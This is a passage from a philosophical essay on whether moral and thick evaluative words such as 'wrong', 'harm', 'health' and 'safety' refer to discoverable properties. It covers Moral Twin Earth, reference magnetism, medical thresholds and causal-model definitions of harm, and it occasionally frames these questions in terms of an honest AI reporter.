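4. So "wrong" refers to different properties on the two planets.
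5. If it does, the Earthling and the twin are talking past each other.
6. But they are not talking past each other. They disagree about whether the killing would be wrong.
7. So moral words do not refer to whatever property regulates their use.

If an Earthling and a twin argued over whether the liquid in a glass was water, a chemist could end the argument by showing that their words stood for different liquids. But if a social scientist showed them what regulated their use of moral words, they would go on arguing about the killing.

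Tristram McPherson counts Moral Twin Earth and the open question argument as the two most influential semantic challenges to realism about norms. As Merli explains in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), the idea behind Moral Twin Earth goes back at least to the 1950s, when R. M. Hare argued that if "good" were mainly a descriptive word, groups with sufficiently different standards could not really disagree about what is good.

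The argument matters for an AI that answers in human words. If one reporter served both planets and followed Boyd's theory, it would tell Earthlings that the killing was not wrong and tell the twins that it was. Both answers would be true according to the theory, but if the two peoples mean the same thing by "wrong", the reporter has misled one of them.

### Whether they disagree

Geirsson rejects the fifth premise because he thinks people can disagree even when their words refer to different things. Suppose someone at a party says that the man drinking a martini is over six feet tall. He means Phil, but Phil's martini glass contains water, and the only man drinking a martini is standing behind him. If a friend replies that Phil isn't that tall, they disagree about Phil's height, although "the man drinking a martini" refers to the man behind him. Similarly, visitors from Earth could argue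 with the inhabitants of Twin Earth about how the "water" there tastes. Scientists also disagreed about phlogiston, even though it never existed.

At the party, however, both speakers have the same man in mind. The Earthling and the twin have the same killing in mind, but they disagree about whether it is wrong. For Geirsson's comparison to work, they would also have to use "wrong" for the same property, despite what the word refers to in their own languages, and it is hard to see which property that would be.

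Geirsson (2014), in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, suggests that "wrong" on Earth and "wrong" on Moral Twin Earth share part of their meaning even though they refer to different properties. Putnam thought that the meaning of "water" included both what it refers to and a stereotype, that of a colourless and tasteless liquid. But "water" has the same stereotype on Earth and Twin Earth, and speakers from the two planets would still stop arguing about what counts as water once they knew the chemistry. The two moral words must therefore share something more than a stereotype if the disagreement is to continue. Presumably it has to do with how people use "wrong" to decide what to do.

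Merli uses this practical side to suggest that "wrong" refers to a natural property, while a person's final conclusion about what to do expresses a commitment rather than describing anything. People can agree that a holiday would be financially crazy and still argue about whether to take it. In the same way, the Earthling and the twin might each speak truly about what is "wrong" in their own sense and still be in conflict over whether to kill the one. Plunkett and Sundell, whose idea of metalinguistic negotiation Olivero applied to pencils, think such people may be arguing about which concept to use.

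In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (2016), J. L. Dowell objects to the evidence for the sixth premise. As Hambly summarises the objection, the intuition that the two peoples disagree is good evidence only if competence in English includes knowing which similarities between our moral words and those of an imaginary language give them the same meaning. Dowell thinks competence requires much less. A speaker has to be able to use the words to communicate, coordinate with others and gather information, and can do this without being an authority on translation.

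Mark van Roojen replied that people do make reliable judgements about translation, even if their competence in their own language isn't what makes them reliable. Hambly expects Dowell to answer that field linguists are the ones qualified to make such judgements, and hopes somebody will ask them. A defender of Boyd should be careful with Dowell's argument, because Dowell also rejects the idea that competent speakers implicitly know what makes a word apply to something, and notes that Putnam's original argument about water arguably depends on that idea. It would be awkward to defend the comparison between "good" and "water" in a way that weakened the case for externalism about "water".

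Horgan and Timmons assume that competent speakers agree in treating a word like "water" as standing for the same substance in every possible situation. Nobody tested this as a premise of their argument for almost thirty years, and English speakers then turned out to agree less than the argument requires. Studies of whether people believe in objective moral truth also conflict. Many found that people reject moral relativism, but in a survey with a newer design, most participants denied that there were objective truths about most or all moral issues. None of these studies tests the sixth premise directly, because someone who denies that either planet is objectively right might still think that the two disagree.

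### Whether the two practices would stay apart

In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Pekka Väyrynen (2018) defends Boyd by considering how the two communities would develop. He points out that Boyd's theory includes an epistemic condition: a property must regulate a word in a way that brings speakers closer to the truth about that property. Suppose both communities go on reasoning for a long time, without bias or bad luck. If their uses of "good" converge, they were very probably talking about the same property all along. Boyd's theory then implies that they really disagreed at the start, as Horgan and Timmons say.

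If they don't converge, Väyrynen argues, at most one of them is getting closer to the truth about moral goodness, and there must be some reason why the other is not. Perhaps its word plays a different role in people's lives, or it began with worse beliefs, or its methods of reasoning are less reliable. He thinks that adding any of these details makes it unclear whether the two words have the same reference, so the sixth premise loses its support.

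This defence assumes that moral goodness exists and that only one community tracks it. But the twins might be getting steadily closer to the truth about the property that regulates their own word, using methods as well suited to that property as ours are to the one that regulates our word. Boyd's condition would then hold on both planets, for different properties. Väyrynen considers this possibility and thinks it would be unclear whether the twins were still talking about goodness. People who had the original intuition will probably keep it, though, because the twins still condemn the killing and would try to stop it.

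Boyd described a similar possibility for human beings, in which there are two stable ways to balance the basic human goods, each neglecting some needs, and no way to combine them. In that case, he thought, "good" would partly refer to each, and people would have to separate the two senses to resolve their disagreements. He conceded that this would refute moral realism as ordinarily understood, although each community would still have facts about its own form of goodness to discover.

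Merli gives reasons to expect convergence. People on Earth already hold a wide range of moral views, including views based on duty, yet Horgan and Timmons grant for the sake of argument that one property regulates moral talk here. If so, a small difference between the two planets shouldn't give their words different referents. Merli also suspects that few moral theories would survive full scrutiny. Someone who accepts that there is always some reason to promote the good may find it hard to avoid concluding that only consequences matter. Peter Singer, for instance, argues from principles that seem innocent to conclusions that many people find bizarre.

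Merli thinks that if the two communities did end up with different theories, we should rely on the judgement of our better-informed successors on Earth. He expects these successors, having considered and rejected a morality of duty, to say that the twins mean something else by "right". But people who reject a moral theory after careful thought usually conclude that its supporters are mistaken, not that they are talking about something else. The claim that few theories are stable also helps only if exactly one is. If a theory of consequences and a theory of duty would both survive, as many followers of Kant would insist, Horgan and Timmons can restate their thought experiment with those two theories.

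### One person on two planets

Hambly's version of the argument involves only one person. It adapts a case from Paul Boghossian, in which a man called Peter moves from Earth to Putnam's Twin Earth without knowing it. After living there for some time, he has two concepts that he can't tell apart, one for the local liquid, XYZ, and one for the water he remembers from Earth. Suppose he reasons that there is water in this lake and there was water in the lake at home, so there is water in both. His argument is fallacious because "water" refers to a different liquid in each premise.

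Hambly's Simon moves to a planet where a different property regulates "ought". He reasons as follows:

1. James did what he ought to do (Simon has just seen him do it).
2. John did what he ought to do (Simon remembers this from Earth).
3. So James and John have each done what they ought to do at least once.

On a causal theory, Simon makes the same mistake as Peter. Hambly finds this very hard to believe, because Simon's "ought" doesn't seem to change its meaning between the premises. Peter's case is less clear. If our own lakes had turned out to contain XYZ, "water" would have referred to XYZ, so Peter may need to know where he is to know what "water" refers to. But people don't seem to need to know which planet they come from to work out what "ought" refers to.

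Simon would notice that the people around him called different actions right than he did, whereas Peter could not notice any difference in the water. Hambly replies that people on Earth often apply "ought" differently from their neighbours without concluding that the neighbours have a different concept.

This version avoids several of the replies to Horgan and Timmons. Simon isn't disagreeing with anyone, so it doesn't matter whether disagreement requires shared reference. He also doesn't have to compare two languages, so Dowell's objection doesn't apply directly. But the argument still rests on an intuition about sameness of meaning, and it assumes that Simon acquires the local concept simply by joining in local life. A defender of Boyd could say that Simon keeps using the word he learned on Earth, at least for a while. Väyrynen and Merli can still reply that if both planets' moral practices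 would converge on the same property, Simon has had only one concept throughout.

### Reference magnets

Another way to have moral words on both planets refer to the same property is to hold that some properties are easier to refer to than others. David Lewis developed this idea in the 1980s. Any finite record of how people use a word fits countless properties. The way people have used "gold" so far fits the property of being gold, but also the property of being either gold or a pebble that nobody has yet seen. Lewis thought that the word refers to gold because being gold is the more natural property. Philosophers call this reference magnetism, and call the favoured properties natural or elite.

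Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson applied it to moral words in *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem* (2016). They illustrate it with a toy theory, in which a word refers to whichever property has the highest total of two scores, one for how well the property fits the way people use the word and one for how elite it is. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Candidate for "wrong" | Fit on Earth | Fit on Moral Twin Earth | Eliteness | Total on Earth | Total on Moral Twin Earth |
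|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property of consequences | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Property of duties | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The property of consequences has the higher total of fit and eliteness on both planets. The twins therefore refer to it too, even though the property of duties fits their use better. Much of what they say about wrongness is then false. The two peoples really disagree, and Simon's reasoning is valid. But if the two properties were equally elite, fit alone would determine what the word refers to, and it would again refer to different properties on the two planets.

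So the solution works only if one moral property is privileged, or elite, and lies close enough to what both peoples say. Someone who doubts that there is such a property has no reason to accept the solution, and someone who believes in one still has to explain what makes it elite. Lewis measured eliteness by how short a property's definition would be in terms of fundamental physics. A definition of "maximises happiness" in those terms might be infinitely long, and so might the definitions of rival properties. Laura and François Schroeter find it incredible that what we ought to do could depend on how many logical connectives such a definition needs.

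Dunaway and McPherson propose instead that elite properties are the ones that credible disciplines recognise, and that moral theory may be one of these disciplines. Hambly reports an objection from Michael Rubin, who asks what moral properties would have to explain to count as elite. Perhaps they explain social facts, as when injustice makes a society unstable. But a grossly unequal society would probably count as unjust by both Kantian standards and standards based on consequences, so each planet's version of injustice would explain the instability equally well.

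Alternatively, moral properties might explain moral facts, such as why someone ought to keep a promise. The proposal would then be close to Sayre-McCord's view in *Good on Twin Earth* (1997) that moral words refer to the kinds that matter in moral theory. He argues that we let chemists tell us what gold is, but we don't let scientists tell us what justice is, except where our moral theory treats their findings as relevant. This is a reasonable description of how people argue about morality, but as Hambly observes, it is very different from a causal theory, because moral theories don't offer causal explanations. An AI's predictor could model every cause and effect in human history without showing which moral theory was best, so someone would have to settle that before the reporter could answer.

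Magnetism can also separate what a word refers to from what people use it to communicate. Suppose everyone says "wrong" when they think an action breaks a duty, and everyone understands it that way. If magnetism makes the word refer to a property of consequences instead, a reporter that used it correctly would mislead its whole audience.

### Knowing what is wrong and deciding what to do

Timothy Williamson defends moral realism in *Good as Usual* (2025) without claiming that the two communities' moral words refer to the same thing. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) says Williamson thinks two groups can both express truths that don't depend on anyone's mind, even if their words stand for different properties. They could still argue about whose distinction is more natural.

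Clarke-Doane agrees, but thinks this leaves the practical question unanswered. Suppose we know that we ought to kill the one to save the five, and also that we ought not to in the twins' sense of "ought". We still have to decide which "ought" to follow, which Clarke-Doane calls a "new open question". Learning that our word "ought" refers to the first property wouldn't help, because that is a fact about our language. He doesn't think eliteness would help either, and borrows an example from Matti Eklund about two communities that use "tasty" for different properties. Even if one community's property corresponded to a chemical element in the food, it wouldn't follow that this community had better taste.

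A realist could answer that knowing what one ought to do just *is* having settled what to do. Clarke-Doane replies that this is either another factual claim, which the twins could match with their own version of "settling", or the expression of a commitment, in which case something other than knowledge has settled what to do. His argument applies whether or not people on the two planets mean the same thing by "wrong". It also strengthens Merli's explanation of why they seem to disagree, since they would conflict over the killing even if each side spoke truly in its own language. That explanation does not extend to Simon, who isn't deciding what to do when he concludes that James and John have each done what they ought.

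## What do harm, health and safety refer to?

We learn almost nothing about what happened when someone calls an action wrong, but calling it cruel both condemns it and tells us that a person or an animal suffered. Philosophers call words like "cruel" and "honest" thick, and words like "good" and "wrong" thin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that applying a thick word to something seems to require both evaluating and describing it.

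"Harm", "health" and "safety" mix fact and evaluation in much the same way, but with more fact. A doctor can measure many of the things that make a patient ill, and an engineer can estimate how likely a bridge is to fall. If a thick word refers partly to something people can discover, as chemists discovered what gold is, these three words are good places to look for it.

### Whether fact and evaluation separate

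Suppose calling an action cruel means saying that it causes needless suffering and that this is bad. One could then set the evaluation aside and ask what the description refers to. One objection is that "needless" is already a judgement, and any replacement may be one too.

John McDowell made a general argument of this kind in 1981. He doubted that an outsider who didn't grasp a community's concerns could learn to apply its thick words to new cases, because the things a word covers might have nothing in common that the outsider could describe in neutral terms. Philosophers call this lack of a neutral common feature shapelessness. If McDowell is right about "cruel", samples of cruelty share no neutral nature, so the word can't refer the way "gold" does. Hilary Putnam, who had argued that even "pencil" refers that way, sided with McDowell about "cruel" in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy*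 (2002).

Rosalind Hursthouse adds that even toddlers can know how to follow the rule "Be kind to your brother". The encyclopedia's supplement on thick concepts notes that this fits badly with the idea that people understand "kind" through thin words such as "good". Her observation is weak evidence, though, because a toddler can also pick out dogs without being able to say what makes something a dog, and dogs still have a nature.

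Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka replied to McDowell in 2009 that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a word's meaning can be separated even if nobody can list what belongs to the description. On their analysis, calling a distribution of goods "just" means saying that it is good and that it has some unspecified properties, of a certain general kind, that make any distribution with them good. This may be right about what "just" means, but it gives little help with reference, because we still have to judge what makes a distribution good before we can work out which distributions the word covers.

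With "health", "harm" and "safety" it is easier to see where the facts run out, because philosophers, doctors and engineers have written down definitions.

### Health as normal function

The constitution of the World Health Organization defines health as "a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being". By that standard, hardly anyone is healthy for long. Christopher Boorse has argued since the 1970s for a much narrower definition that involves no evaluation. In *A Second Rebuttal on Health* (2014), he says that a person has a pathological condition if some part of the body functions less well than is statistically normal for humans of the same sex and age. He defines health as the absence of such conditions.

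For Boorse, the function of a part is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction. To find out whether a thirty-year-old woman has healthy kidneys, one would measure how well kidneys filter blood in women of about her age and check whether hers fall well below that level. The result doesn't depend on whether she feels ill or minds her condition.

On Boorse's definition, everyone can be wrong about health, as everyone once was about water. A man with a tumour that causes no symptoms is not healthy, even if neither he nor his doctor suspects it. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a disease he called drapetomania. He was wrong by this definition, because a person can want to escape without any part of them malfunctioning.

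However, the definition leaves two things for somebody to choose. One is the comparison group. Elselijn Kingma pointed out in 2007 that Boorse compares people with others of their age and sex, but not heavy drinkers with other heavy drinkers, among whom a scarred liver may be normal. She argued that biology alone does not determine this choice. Boorse can answer that the sexes differ in how their bodies are built to work, whereas drinkers are built like other people. That answer works well for drinkers but less well for people with a genetic condition, whose bodies are also built differently from the start, and whom Boorse does not want to compare only with one another.

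The other choice is how far below normal counts as pathological. If doctors counted the lowest 5 percent of kidney function as pathological, then 5 percent of people in every country and every century would have pathological kidney function, however well or badly their kidneys worked. Boorse conceded in 1977 that the cut-off is a matter of convention, as it is whenever people apply statistical normality to a continuous variable.

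### Harmful dysfunction, and disease as something bad

Jerome Wakefield put an evaluation back into the definition in 1992. He was writing about mental disorder but meant his account to cover physical disorder too. It says that a person has a disorder if some internal mechanism fails to do what evolution selected it to do *and* this harms the person by the standards of their culture. Fused toes that cause no trouble are not a disorder, even if they are a dysfunction, because they do no harm. Grief over a death is painful, but it is not a disorder if grieving is part of how the mind normally works.

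Wakefield explicitly modelled the factual half of this account, dysfunction, on Kripke and Putnam. Two hundred years before Darwin, William Harvey knew that the heart's function was to pump blood. Wakefield argues that this was possible because people took clear examples, such as eyes that see and hearts that pump, and used "function" for whatever hidden process accounts for them. That process turned out to be natural selection. So "dysfunction" might refer to something with a discoverable nature, even if "disorder" doesn't.

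Scott Lilienfeld and Lori Marino objected in 1995 that many of the abilities we care about are not products of natural selection in the sense Wakefield's account requires. People have been reading for only a few thousand years, so they can hardly have evolved a mechanism for it, yet dyslexia looks like a disorder. Wakefield can reply that in dyslexia some older mechanism has failed, and that the failure shows up in reading. This may well be true, but it means that nobody can be certain dyslexia is a disorder until somebody finds the mechanism. A defender of hidden natures should be happy to accept that uncertainty, but it probably won't satisfy a parent who wants help for a child.

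Others think disease is bad by definition. Peter Sedgwick argued in 1973 that potato blight counts as a disease only because people want to eat potatoes. If we cultivated the parasite instead, we would call the blight a good crop. But people consider many things bad that aren't diseases, such as poverty and a bad haircut, so the definition needs further conditions. Rachel Cooper proposed in 2002 that a disease is a condition that is bad to have, that makes the sufferer unlucky, and that medicine could in principle treat.

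Cartwright's diagnosis is a problem for the cruder versions of this view, since slave owners thought it was bad when enslaved people ran away. The natural reply is that a disease has to be bad for the person who has it. That seems right, but then whether a condition is a disease depends on what is really good or bad for that person, rather than on the community's actual attitudes.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health*, the recent tendency is to see both empirical and normative judgements in concepts of disease. *Health and disease between naturalism and normativism* argues that a theory can lie between those two positions. Medical thresholds, for example, combine empirical and normative judgements.

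### What happened to blood pressure in 2017

In November 2017, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. (The higher number is the pressure when the heart beats, and the lower is the pressure between beats.) Paul Muntner and colleagues estimated from national survey data that this change in definition alone raised the share of US adults with hypertension from 32 to 46 percent, adding about 31 million people. A woman whose reading stayed at 134/84 went from having what doctors called prehypertension to having hypertension.

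The evidence suggests that the old line wasn't a mistake about where hypertension really begins. In 2002 the Prospective Studies Collaboration pooled data on a million adults and found that the risk of dying from a stroke or heart disease climbs steadily from a reading of about 115/75. In middle age it roughly doubles with every 20 points on the higher number. The risk doesn't jump at 130 or 140, so there is no boundary there to discover.

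Trials can show how patients fare under different blood pressure targets. In SPRINT, an American trial published in 2015, patients whose doctors aimed for a systolic pressure below 120 had about a quarter fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events than those with a target of 140. They also fainted more often and had more kidney injuries. To decide from such results what counts as high blood pressure, somebody has to judge how many kidney injuries a prevented stroke is worth, and whether it does people good to learn that they have a disease.

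The American Academy of Family Physicians declined to endorse the 2017 guideline. In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology kept 140/90 as the line for hypertension and introduced a category of "elevated" pressure below it, while the American guideline of 2025 stayed at 130/80. The woman with 134/84 therefore has hypertension in Chicago but only elevated blood pressure in Paris, though her doctors might treat her the same way in both cities. Muntner and colleagues found that the 2017 guideline raised the share of adults recommended drugs only from 34 to 36 percent, because it advised most of the people it newly classed as hypertensive to change their diet and habits instead.

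An account of "healthy" has to cover both hypertension and diseases like primary aldosteronism, in which the adrenal glands make too much of a hormone and this raises the blood pressure. A causal theorist could say that hypertension is only a named risk factor and that real diseases are different, since a patient can have primary aldosteronism for years while every doctor misses it. This is a fair point about primary aldosteronism, and Putnam made it about tuberculosis.

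In January 2025 a commission of *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology*, led by Francesco Rubino, proposed new criteria for diagnosing obesity. Doctors usually diagnose it from the body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, with 30 as the cut-off. The commission recommended confirming that a person has excess fat, for instance by measuring the waist. It reserved the term "clinical obesity" for people in whom the fat has impaired an organ or seriously limits everyday activities such as washing and dressing. People with excess fat and no such problems have "preclinical obesity", which the commission did not regard as a disease.

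This moves the definition towards Boorse and Wakefield, because it now depends on how the body works as well as its size. It also counts some obesity as a disease, which answers a long-running question. But people still had to choose how large a waist is too large, and that choice affects how many people count as obese. When Lindsay Fourman and colleagues applied the new criteria to about 300,000 Americans in 2025, the share with obesity of either kind rose from 43 to 69 percent.

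Physiologists can discover how an organ works, what normally happens to it with age, and what has gone wrong in a particular disease. They can't discover in the same way which group to compare a patient with, or how much risk or loss of function is enough for a diagnosis. Wakefield's account also requires settling whether the condition harms anyone.

### Harm as a comparison

An event can leave people worse off than they were before without harming them. In Alastair Norcross's example, a doctor treats a dying patient whose pain is increasing, and the treatment slows the increase without stopping it. The doctor has helped the patient, even though the patient is worse off than before.

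Most philosophers therefore compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Carlson (2018) gives the standard wording of the counterfactual comparative account. If W stands for how well off a person is overall, it comes to this:

*Event e harms person S if and only if W(S, had e not occurred) > W(S, given that e occurred).*

The amount of harm an event does to someone is the difference between how well off they are and how well off they would have been without it. This definition correctly classifies broken wrists and burglaries as harms, and it explains how a theft can harm someone who never notices it.

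Ben Bradley described two cases that the formula seems to get wrong. In one, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack hadn't, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The formula therefore implies that the heart attack didn't harm him, though it killed him. Philosophers call this pre-emption. In the other case, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the formula implies that Batman harmed him, though Batman seems only to have failed to do him a favour. Bradley concluded that the notion of harm was "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it.

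The phrase "had e not occurred" also leaves open which alternative to compare e with. In another of Norcross's examples, someone sits in front of a hundred buttons that control how much pain a victim will suffer. If she presses nothing, he will be in the worst agony. Button 99 makes it slightly less bad, and so on down to button 0, which spares him entirely. She presses 99, which benefits him compared with doing nothing but is dreadful compared with pressing 0. Comparing her act with what she would most likely have done instead doesn't help, because a sufficiently vicious person could then claim to have benefited his victims whenever he would probably have done something worse otherwise.

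Norcross thinks the conversation determines what an act is compared with when someone calls it a harm. If a father leaves his son half the estate, people discussing the son's plans for the whole estate can truly say that the will harmed him, while people discussing how badly he treated his father can truly say that it benefited him. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston 2025) defends the standard account and disputes Norcross's verdict about the buttons. It also points out that, if Norcross were right, a person could truthfully say, "Yesterday I called the act a harming, and what I said was true, but the act was not a harming."

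That does sound absurd, but less so if the speaker names the comparison each time, as Eggleston allows a defender of Norcross might say. "Near" is similar. A village can be near by car but not on foot, and nobody concludes that distances are unreal. An honest reporter could avoid the problem by stating the comparison.

In *The Real Problem with Counterfactual Accounts of Harm*, Adam Wingårdh (2026) argues that the trouble goes well beyond special cases. In most ordinary cases of harm, he thinks, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor true that the victim wouldn't have been. For example, if a burglar had not stolen a woman's jewellery on Tuesday, she might have kept it for life or lost it to another burglar on Wednesday, and perhaps nothing settles which. If Wingårdh is right, the formula doesn't determine whether someone was harmed even in cases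 where people have no doubt.

### Harm in causal models

Computer scientists have tried to defend the notion with causal models. These models list variables, such as whether a patient gets a drug and whether she recovers, with equations for how each depends on the others. One can change a variable from its actual value and calculate what would have happened. The uncertainty that worries Wingårdh can then be expressed as probabilities, if one can get the model right.

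Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparative account into a quantity. They compare the action with a *default action* that somebody has to specify. Leaving out some details, if action a led to outcome y, the harm is

*h(a, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, y) × max{0, U(y′) − U(y)}.*

The sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default action might have led to. P(y′ | a, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y′, given what actually happened, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The "max" means that only cases in which the default would have been better add to the harm, so good luck for one patient can't cancel an injury to another.

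Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a *default utility* instead, which is a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harmful. On their definition an action harms a person if

1. the outcome is worse for the person than the default, and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They handle Batman's death with a more careful definition of causation. To test whether the heart attack caused it, we can hold other facts fixed as they actually were. One such fact is that the cannonball did not kill Batman, since he was already dead when it hit him. If we hold that fixed and take away the heart attack, he lives. So the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

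Whether Batman harms Robin by not giving him the golf clubs depends on the default. Robin had no reason to expect them, so it makes sense to set the default at not having them, and by that default Batman hasn't harmed him. Now suppose Batman eats out and leaves no tip. The causal structure is the same, and the utilities can be too. Yet in the United States, where waiters live partly on tips, many people would say he had harmed the waiter, while in much of Europe they wouldn't. Beckers and colleagues conclude that the difference must come from the default. Once an American and a European who disagree about the case know each other's customs, they may have nothing left to dispute, unlike the two peoples in the story of Moral Twin Earth.

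### Two treatments with the same death rate

An example from Richens and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. Half the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. A gentle treatment cures 60 percent and does nothing for the other 40 percent, half of whom die of the disease. A drastic treatment cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. The outcome statistics are the same for both, since a fifth of the patients die either way, but doctors prefer the gentle treatment.

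Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default action. Under that default, the gentle treatment harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would also have died without it. The drastic treatment kills 20 percent of patients, half of whom would have recovered on their own, so it harms 10 percent.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, get different figures. They set the default at recovery, since good treatments exist, and compare each option with all the others. The drastic treatment causes all the deaths that follow it, even those of patients the disease would have killed anyway, just as the heart attack caused Batman's death. It therefore harms 20 percent of patients. Of the 20 percent who die after the gentle treatment, four in five would have survived the drastic one, if the two treatments' effects are independent. So the gentle treatment harms 0.2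 × 0.8, or 16 percent.

Richens and colleagues treat leaving patients untreated as the default, so by their method it harms nobody. By the method of Beckers and colleagues, it harms every patient who dies and whom at least one treatment would have saved. Half of untreated patients die, and both treatments fail in 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percent, of cases, so leaving patients untreated harms 0.5 × 0.92, or 46 percent, of them.

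| Option | Deaths | Harm by the method of Richens and colleagues | Harm by the method of Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle treatment | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Drastic treatment | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |

Beckers and colleagues object that under Richens and colleagues' rival method, a hospital could avoid all harm by turning everyone away. Richens and colleagues do allow other defaults, such as standard clinical practice. Beckers and colleagues reply that with that default, a doctor who follows standard practice and sets off a rare and terrible allergic reaction hasn't harmed the patient, which seems false. Their own method also has the odd result that a doctor who chooses the gentle treatment harms 16 percent of her patients only because a treatment that might have killed them was also available.

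Both sides agree about how many patients die, why they die, and what would have happened to them otherwise. They disagree about the standard of comparison and, to some extent, about what counts as a cause.

### What a causal model leaves out

The model doesn't supply the utilities either. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three ways of managing latent tuberculosis:

- Without treatment, a sixth of patients die within a year and the rest stay as they are.
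- With strong antibiotics, half recover with some side effects, and half end up with an infection that resists strong drugs.
- With weak antibiotics, a sixth recover completely, and the rest end up with an infection that resists weak drugs.

Suppose we measure harm by how many patients do worse. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds worse off than no treatment. A doctor who started with no treatment and kept switching to the option that looked less harmful would end up with weak antibiotics, which are more harmful than no treatment by the same measure.

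The circle arises because the count leaves out how much better or worse each patient does, so avoiding death counts for no more than avoiding nausea. Giving each outcome a number and comparing averages removes the circle, but the ranking of treatments then depends on the numbers. Two of Sawant and Stensrud's scales put the six possible outcomes in the same order yet produce exactly opposite rankings of the treatments. On the first, any form of tuberculosis is far worse than being cured, and strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last. On the second, latent tuberculosis is almost as good as a cure and an infection that resists strong drugs is nearly as bad as death, so no treatment comes first and strong antibiotics last.

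Richens and colleagues found that even a model that includes utilities and a default action can leave open whether one person harmed another. In one of their cases, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In another, Alice shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The two cases have identical causal diagrams, yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob by stealing from him, while some philosophers think she did not harm him by shooting him. To get these verdicts, Richens and colleagues ignore Alice's effect on Eve in the theft but count it in the shooting. They accept that whether Alice harmed Bob has no unambiguous answer until someone says which kind of harm they mean.

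Whether an act counts as harm also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that swerves into a fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its owner, Bob. The manufacturer compares the swerve with doing nothing. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered around the obstacle. Their definition shows exactly where the two disagree, but it doesn't determine whether alerting Bob should count as one of the alternatives.

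These definitions could still be useful to an AI that has to report harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an AI expects from a decision in terms of the AI's own internal causal model, which is roughly what an honest reporter would consult. But the definition requires a measure of which outcomes are good and a baseline decision to compare with, and the AI would have to get these from somewhere else.

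Some of that can be discovered too. A reporter can find out what a patient cares about, or whether people in a given country tip. It is harder to see what there is to find out about euthanasia. Beckers and colleagues say that people disagree about whether the default for someone in great pain is to go on living. They offer no general recipe for choosing a default, because many different factors can bear on it. This looks much like the shapelessness that McDowell described. The formal definitions separate the facts in "harm" from the evaluation, and they show that the causal facts can have a structure nobody has noticed. The evaluation that remains in the default may be as hard to describe in neutral terms as cruelty is.

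In the story of the missing diamond, the insurer pays the claim and is poorer than if the diamond had stayed in the vault. But insurers routinely pay claims, and this one set its premiums to account for them. Whether the theft harmed the insurer depends on whether the default for comparison is a year with no robberies or a year with the usual number. The guard who loses her job is more clearly harmed, since few people would treat unemployment as the default for a competent guard.

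### Safety and tolerable risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for committees that draft safety standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Defining safety therefore involves every choice that goes into defining health and harm, plus a choice about which risks are tolerable.

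The Guide's 2014 edition defines a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. The Guide notes that the public often takes "safe" to mean free of all danger. It advises against using the word as a label, and recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet".

In practice, regulators and committees decide what risk is tolerable. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that a risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year was about the most a worker should face, and 1 in 10,000 the most an employer should impose on the public. Suppose a chemical plant exposes both its workers and a family next door to a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year. By these figures the risk may be tolerable for the workers, if the company has done what it reasonably can to reduce it, but not for the family. The same plant can therefore be safe for the workers but not for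 the family, even though each person faces the same risk.

The difference makes sense because workers get paid and can leave. Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when somebody else imposes them. But the risks people accept aren't always the ones they have reason to accept. Gerd Gigerenzer observed that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more of them died on the roads. If safety depends only on which risks people accept, driving was safe that autumn and flying was not, even though driving was more dangerous.

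A whole society can be wrong about what is safe. In the 1930s builders put asbestos into houses and schools, and most of the people who lived and worked there did not know that the fibres could kill them. They would not have tolerated the risk if they had known how large it was, so the buildings were already unsafe before researchers discovered the danger. To that extent "safe" is like "gold". But the researchers discovered the size of the risk, not the level at which a risk becomes intolerable.

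The size of a risk is also hard to settle, because a probability depends on what one knows. An engineer who has inspected a bridge in the usual way may put the chance of collapse this year at one in a million. A predictor that has modelled a hidden crack may give a probability of nine in ten. We would want an honest reporter to use the predictor's figure. But if the predictor were good enough, nearly every probability would be close to 0 or 1, and a bridge that was not going to fall this year would count as safe even if it was badly built. People who ask whether a bridge is safe usually also want to know how much could go wrong before it fell, and somebody has to decide which possibilities to count.

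## How do ordinary speakers apply these words in experiments?

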